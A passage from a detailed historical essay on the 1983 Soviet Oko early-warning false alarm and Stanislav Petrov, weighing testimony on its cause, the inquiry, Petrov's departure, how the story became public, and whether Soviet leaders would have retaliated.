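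Ordinary scattering fits the reported time best. The sunlight needed to turn through only about 46 degrees to reach the satellite, and clouds scatter more light forwards than sideways or back, so no special alignment was necessary. One objection is that similar conditions must have been common on autumn afternoons, so the computer should have raised similar alarms often. This may not be a serious objection, since the Russian Nuclear Forces Project describes false alarms as a regular occurrence and this one as more serious than the rest. Sunlight scattered by high clouds is still the most plausible trigger, but the published time and orbit do not support the rare mirror alignment that made the explanation famous.

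### Why another satellite did not expose the error

Oko guarded against glare by overlapping its satellites' observation periods. This safeguard was probably missing on 26 September because the orbital slots on either side of Cosmos-1382 were empty. If Cosmos-1382 was near its apogee, as Forden and colleagues say, no other Oko satellite was in a position to show that its launch reports were false.

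The satellite launched in July for slot 6 never reached its working orbit. In that orbit, it would have followed a path about 40 degrees round from that of Cosmos-1382 and viewed the bases from a different position, so light that reached one satellite strongly might have missed the other. It is not known whether the computer at Serpukhov-15 would have compared the two satellites' signals before raising an alarm.

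### Praise, reprimand and departure

Petrov's superiors at first approved of what he had done. Sobinov told Votintsev that night that Petrov and the whole crew had acted correctly under their instructions. Votintsev asked about some details, criticised nobody, and later said Petrov had acted competently. Sobinov is a useful witness because he dismisses Petrov's later fame as political speculation and had no wish to exaggerate the story. He also recalls that Petrov took the crew's reports into account, which weakens the claim that Petrov broke the rules by considering more than the computer's readouts.

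Those who gave the approval had a stake in it. Sobinov was answering for his own unit, and Votintsev's side in the commission needed the crew to be blameless so that the fault would fall on the developers.

Petrov nevertheless received a reprimand for the entries missing from his log. He believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, he also believed that they tried to blame human error when the real problem was flawed hardware rushed into service. Gavrilin's recollections partly support him, because the designers' representative did try to shift the blame to the crews. But that was one faction's position, and Votintsev, who ran the subcommission, fought it.

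The faction does not seem to have won. Votintsev recalled that Ustinov took the commission's report without asking questions or ordering any punishments. The semi-official history describes a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. Both accounts may be true if the conversation took place on another occasion. Someone lower in the chain of command could have reprimanded Petrov for poor record-keeping without the commission finding that he had caused the alarm.

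It is harder to establish why Petrov left the service. PIR Center found three reasons in his interviews: his wife's poor health, the late log entries and the search for a scapegoat. It treats the variety as a sign of embellishment, but the reasons are compatible. Petrov could have left to look after his wife and also felt that an unfair reprimand had ended his prospects.

PIR Center says the military discharged Petrov because he had disclosed the events of that night without permission. It cites no document or witness, and the claim fits badly with the rest of its article, which dates the first public mention of the incident to a 1993 interview with Votintsev. For the claim to be true, Petrov would have had to reveal the secret privately before then, or still be in uniform at about 54. His wife's health and the aftermath of the inquiry are more believable reasons, although both rest on his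 word.

### Repairs and successor satellites

Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union changed both the software and the hardware to filter out such events, but they give no details. The Soviet Union also filled gaps in the constellation. Podvig's launch table shows eight launches into Oko's elliptical orbits between December 1983 and October 1984, including satellites for slots 3 and 8, which had been empty on the night of the alarm. Slot 8 was next to the slot of Cosmos-1382. Some of these launches replaced ageing satellites, so the alarm may not have prompted them all.

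The best-known fix was Cosmos-1546, a geostationary satellite that the Soviet Union launched in March 1984. In May it reached its position over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west. It was an ordinary Oko satellite with the same grazing view, but it lay almost due east of Malmstrom, while the other satellites at apogee lay to the north-east. Reflected sunlight was therefore unlikely to cause false detections from both directions at once. The new satellite could also watch the bases continuously, so it could check each of the others in turn.

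Forden and colleagues treat this deployment of geostationary satellites as consistent with their cloud explanation, and Forden writes that its purpose was apparently to provide a second viewing angle. The deployment followed the alarm, but the Soviet Union had planned it earlier. Podvig records an experimental launch into geostationary orbit in 1975, and in 1981 the Soviet Union registered seven geostationary positions for warning satellites, with four due to begin work in 1982. The alarm may still have hastened the programme or changed its priorities.

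Podvig notes that direct sunlight and reflections from clouds could blind the extra satellite too. Forden and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union reserved a matching position on the other side of the United States, so that at sunrise or sunset at least one of the two satellites would not be pointed towards the Sun.

Russia has since replaced Oko with a system called EKS or Kupol. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive*, the new system seemed to have only three working satellites left in March 2025. The project described the satellites as "not in good shape" that December and wrote on 1 January 2026 that they "may not be dead yet", so Russia's ability to detect launches from space in 2026 is uncertain.

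## How the story became public and how close it came to war

The alarm became public in 1993, when General Votintsev's memoirs ran in four issues of the Russian *Military-Historical Journal* under the title "Unknown Forces of a Vanished Superpower". The usual account misdates this to 1998.

### The first accounts in print

Votintsev's passage on the alarm, reprinted in the volume by Поздеев, very probably comes from the journal's tenth issue. Podvig's 2002 history cites page 38 of that issue for Oko's entry into combat duty, which the reprint mentions in the sentence just before the alarm.

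In a short passage, Votintsev wrote that data from a satellite had led to the false conclusion that the United States had launched missiles en masse. He added that it was easy to imagine what decision the country's leaders might have faced. He named Petrov, gave his post and called him a true professional who had assessed the situation instantly. He did not mention five launches, a siren, telephone calls or any doubts on Petrov's part.

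A second account came out the same year. Sobinov, the unit's commander, recalls it as an article by Dmitry Likhanov in the newspaper *Sovershenno sekretno* ("Top Secret"), titled "How It Was on the Night of 25 to 26 September 1983", and thinks that Votintsev's memoir may have prompted it. If he remembers the title correctly, the September date was in print by 1993, although the memoir gave July. Likhanov had presumably talked to someone who served at the centre. PIR Center traces the first mention of Petrov to a 1993 interview with Votintsev, by which it may mean either the memoir or an interview in the newspaper.

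Podvig's 2002 history cites Votintsev many times, always from the 1993 articles, so there is no sign that he published anything new about the alarm in 1998. Petrov's own story reached the West that year, when BBC News carried Alan Little's report "How I stopped nuclear war" on 21 October. Hoffman's article in the *Washington Post* followed in February 1999. Petrov described the scene in the control room and his own uncertainty, adding to Votintsev's few sentences, which had given a name, a cause and a verdict.

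### How the story spread

In March 2000, Forden and colleagues described the episode to engineers in a paper with "Colonel Petrov's good judgment" in its subtitle. Petrov received his first prize in May 2004, when the Association of World Citizens, a group based in San Francisco, gave him a trophy and $1,000. Lebedev's article appeared the same day. In January 2006 Petrov travelled to New York, where the association honoured him again at the United Nations and the broadcaster Walter Cronkite interviewed him. A 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky led some online communities to mark 26 September as Petrov Day.

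Hoffman's book came out in 2009. Petrov received the German Media Award in 2012 and the Dresden Prize, worth €25,000, in 2013. *The Man Who Saved the World* premiered in October 2014. Petrov died on 19 May 2017, but the press did not report it widely until September. A year later his daughter accepted a $50,000 award on his behalf.

Most of the detailed interviews therefore date from at least 15 years after the event, when Petrov was already famous. They may still be accurate, but by then he had told the story many times, often to people who were honouring him for it. The later accounts also borrow from one another. Korducki relies on Hoffman's book and quotes Podvig, who had helped Hoffman with archival material and discussed the episode with him. Several publications that agree may therefore go back to one conversation with Petrov.

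### What does not depend on Petrov

Three other officers left recollections. Votintsev and Sobinov reached the centre that night after Petrov had made his report, and Gavrilin joined the inquiry. Their accounts are enough to establish that Oko produced a false launch report, that Petrov was the duty officer and judged it false, and that the defence ministry investigated. All three gave their accounts years later, and no document from 1983 has come to light to check them against.

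They also support some of the finer details. Gavrilin says the false information was of the highest degree of danger, which fits Petrov's memory that the computer gave its report the highest reliability. Sobinov's mention of single missiles fits a series of separate launches better than Votintsev's mass launch does. None of the three gives the number five or the time 00:15. Those details, the siren, the order of the calls and everything about Petrov's reasoning depend on Petrov's own account.

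Gavrilin also backs up Petrov's recollection to Libak, which looked like a slip, that the line between day and night had divided the United States that night. Gavrilin recalls arguing to the subcommission that the false detection came just as the satellite's field of view passed from light into shadow, much as a driver is briefly dazzled on leaving a tunnel. He wanted the engineers to collect data on such crossings and adjust the software to allow for them. Votintsev agreed with great difficulty, and they signed the findings.

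Gavrilin's explanation is fuller than Votintsev's phrase about solar activity, and it does not involve clouds. But it is hard to reconcile with the time most accounts give for the alarm, when the Minuteman bases were in daylight. Either the alarm came later in the night than those accounts say, or Gavrilin meant a different boundary. He may have meant the satellite's passage into the Earth's shadow, which Votintsev's recollections list among the effects engineers did not yet fully understand.

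The semi-official Russian history that dates a similar alarm to July 1983 may not be independent evidence for that date, which could have come from Votintsev's memoir, available since 1993. But its account of a "stern conversation" between the minister and the chief designer does not come from Votintsev, who remembered Ustinov accepting the findings without comment. The history therefore probably had at least one other source.

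Votintsev dates the alarm to July but names Petrov as the duty officer, so it is unlikely that there were two alarms, one in July and one in September. Sobinov, who places the alarm in September, ties it to his first meeting with Votintsev as commander of the unit. The simplest explanation is that Votintsev misremembered the month. He may have confused the alarm with the satellite failure of July 1983.

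### Soviet options for retaliation

Soviet planners had more than one way to respond to an attack, and the options differed in what had to happen before any missile was launched. The popular story is based on the assumption that a confirmed warning would have led to a Soviet launch. In its 2013 article, the BBC made this assumption explicit by describing a nuclear counter-attack as the military's protocol.

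| Option | When missiles are fired | Most that a false satellite alarm could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before any enemy warhead lands | A nuclear attack on the United States |
| Launch under attack | After the first explosions, while the attack continues | A preliminary command |
| Retaliation after an attack | Once the attack is over | A preliminary command |

Launch on warning lets a country fire missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but its leaders have to trust their sensors completely. Under a launch-under-attack policy, the country accepts losing some missiles so that it can be certain the attack is real. It can still launch others because even a well-coordinated strike cannot hit every target at once. A country that plans to retaliate only after an attack relies on enough of its missiles and submarines surviving.

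The preliminary command is part of the two slower options. It readies the strategic forces to retaliate but does not launch any weapons. According to Podvig, the main role of early warning in Soviet decision-making was to trigger this command.

### How far the alarm could have travelled

Podvig counts at least three levels between Petrov and the political leadership that would have assessed the alarm: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The main warning centre was the early-warning army's command post.

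Accounts differ on whether the alarm got past that centre. Podvig and Russia Matters describe automatic forwarding as far as the General Staff. Votintsev also recalled warnings going automatically to the supreme command, on a special display called Krokus, but he was writing about the output of the whole warning system, including its radars. Gavrilin recalls that, "thank God", the false information stayed inside the system and did not reach the country's main command posts. According to the unsigned list *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, Oko's data reached the main warning centre, but the centre issued no false warning to the command posts it served.

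Gavrilin's testimony deserves the most weight here because he took part in the inquiry and had telemetry and other records to consult. It also fits Podvig's 2002 statement that the system "almost generated" a serious false alarm. Automatic forwarding may have existed but required more than Oko's report to trigger it, in which case the alarm stopped one level above Petrov.

Earlier errors seem to have gone further. According to the same list, on 30 July 1978 a radar near Irkutsk detected a Chinese test missile, and the warning system signaled a missile attack to the command posts. It corrected itself 25 seconds later, after calculating that the missile would land in China. The programmers had used a simplified outline of the Soviet border to save computer memory. In March 1979, a crew switched a backup computer to combat duty while it was still running a simulated missile flight from an American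 base to a Soviet city. The list is poorly translated and often gives no source, but it suggests that Soviet commanders had some experience of false warnings.

The quality of the checks is harder to judge. PIR Center argues that the main warning centre would have compared Oko's report with data from other sensors, specifically the over-the-horizon radars. Those radars were too unreliable at detecting a handful of missiles for a lack of detections to prove much, so officers would have had to wait for the border radars.

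### Whether the leaders would have fired

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear strategy who campaigned for disarmament, thought the danger was acute. He believed that leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to respond, "would make a decision to retaliate". He described the whole Soviet system in 1983 as expecting an attack, ready to respond very quickly and prone to mistakes.

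There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were nervous. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By September 1983 Andropov was the Soviet leader. Other documents in the collection show that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would launch a first strike under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn. But this fear does not show how the leaders would have responded to a reported attack. It could have made them quicker to believe an alarm, or more careful to protect their missiles so that they could wait before responding.

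A more direct witness is Colonel General Yesin, who in 1983 was responsible for medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the strategic missile forces. He was interviewed for *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, a Flashback Television documentary that Channel 4 broadcast in 2008. He said that in exercises the senior leaders needed at least three or four minutes to decide, and that missile officers most feared the general secretary would think for too long. Asked what Andropov would have done, Yesin described him receiving news of a launch and using a briefcase that could authorise the use of nuclear weapons from anywhere. This sounds like launch on warning, but Yesin said he was speculating, and the transcript is a rough simultaneous translation.

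Other parts of the interview, however, describe preparations for surviving an attack and then retaliating. During the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983, the share of regiments with the Pioneer missile (the SS-20) in concealed field positions rose from about 10 per cent to about 50, so that the missiles would survive until the leaders had decided. Yesin also said that the Soviet Union had more missiles in its Asian territory, so it would have struck back in any case, though less effectively. Even the rehearsed decisions of three or four minutes fit either reading, since launch under attack also requires leaders to act fast.

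His figures also allow a rough check on whether the leaders would have had to act on Oko's word alone. The border radars could detect a Minuteman with 10 to 15 minutes of its flight left. A decision took three to four minutes, and a Pioneer crew needed about three minutes to fire. If the intercontinental missiles needed about as long, the time to spare after the radars should have detected the attack was:

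shortest: 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 minutes

longest: 15 − 3 − 3 = 9 minutes

Reaching the leaders and sending the codes would have taken up some of this time, leaving little to spare. But even a leader willing to launch on warning could have waited for the radars, which would have detected nothing on 26 September. The much shorter deadline in Yesin's interview, about two minutes for the general secretary, was based on the Pershing II missile, which he thought could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes. The United States had not yet deployed it in September.

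Podvig rejects Blair's premise. He argued in 2022 that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and was only beginning to move towards launch under attack in the 1980s. He wrote that under either plan the leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and that the most drastic response to a false alarm would have been the preliminary command.

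The design of the warning system supports him. Oko could not detect missiles launched from submarines, which could reach Moscow from the North Atlantic in 17 to 22 minutes, according to Podvig's 2002 history. An American surprise attack could have begun with those missiles, so a leadership that relied on launching before enemy missiles landed would have left itself badly exposed. But Podvig also writes in that history that the 1972 plan for an integrated warning system was meant to make launch on warning possible. Soviet planners evidently wanted the option, though Podvig disputes that they ever had it in working order.

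A different objection comes from Colonel General Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of the Soviet forces in Germany. In a 2005 interview quoted in Maloney's *Dangerously Straining the System* (2015), he said that Soviet plans were to strike pre-emptively when tensions first rose in a crisis. Oleg Kalugin, once head of KGB foreign counter-intelligence, also thought the danger was that the leaders might decide to attack first. If they were right, the Soviet Union was not committed to waiting. But the leaders would have ordered a pre-emptive strike because they judged that war was coming, and nothing suggests that they thought so in September. Yesin dates the missile forces' special alert to 2 November, more than a month later. Burlakov's career also makes him a better authority on plans for war in Europe than on the intercontinental forces.

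Podvig has the stronger case on normal Soviet practice, but the evidence is too weak for him to be sure that nobody would have launched. Doctrine could not physically stop a leader who had the means to give the order. Podvig also accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command in the autumn of 1983 could have been dangerous if American intelligence had seen Soviet forces preparing to fire and mistaken this for the start of an attack. Much more would have had to go wrong for Blair's scenario to happen: the officers above Petrov would have had to accept the alarm, and the leaders would have had to ignore the lack of radar confirmation and then depart from the plan Podvig describes.

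### PIR Center's criticism

PIR Center is more critical of the story than Podvig, who thinks Petrov fully deserves praise for his call. It describes the night as "an ordinary routine moment" that the Western media turned into a feat, and calls the story efficient propaganda. Much of its case is based on correspondence with Lieutenant General Lata in February 2020.

PIR Center is right that Petrov had no say over a launch, and right to object to headlines saying that his feat stayed classified for 20 years. The story was in print after ten years, and according to Lata, nobody ordered the incident classified or declassified. Officers understood that such information was restricted, and in the 1990s Votintsev decided that enough time had passed.

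But the alarm was hardly routine if the defence minister appointed a high-level commission to investigate it. Votintsev had also praised Petrov in a Russian military journal, and hinted there at the decision the leaders might have faced, five years before the BBC report, so the Western press did not invent the drama. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a more careful objection in January 2006, stating that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source or system. The mission had an obvious interest in presenting Russian forces as safe, but its statement is consistent with most of what is known about the layers above Serpukhov-15.

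PIR Center also gets two dates wrong. It dates the film to 2004, ten years before its premiere, and Petrov's first award to 2006 instead of 2004.

Its most serious charge, that the military discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident, looks even weaker because he left in 1984. He would have had to reveal the secret within about a year of the alarm, but Petrov said that even his wife knew nothing about it for ten years, which would mean that she learned of it at about the time the Russian press did. After leaving the army, he went to work for the research institute that had developed the warning system. A secret military institute is unlikely to have hired a man whom the army had just dismissed for revealing the system's worst failure.
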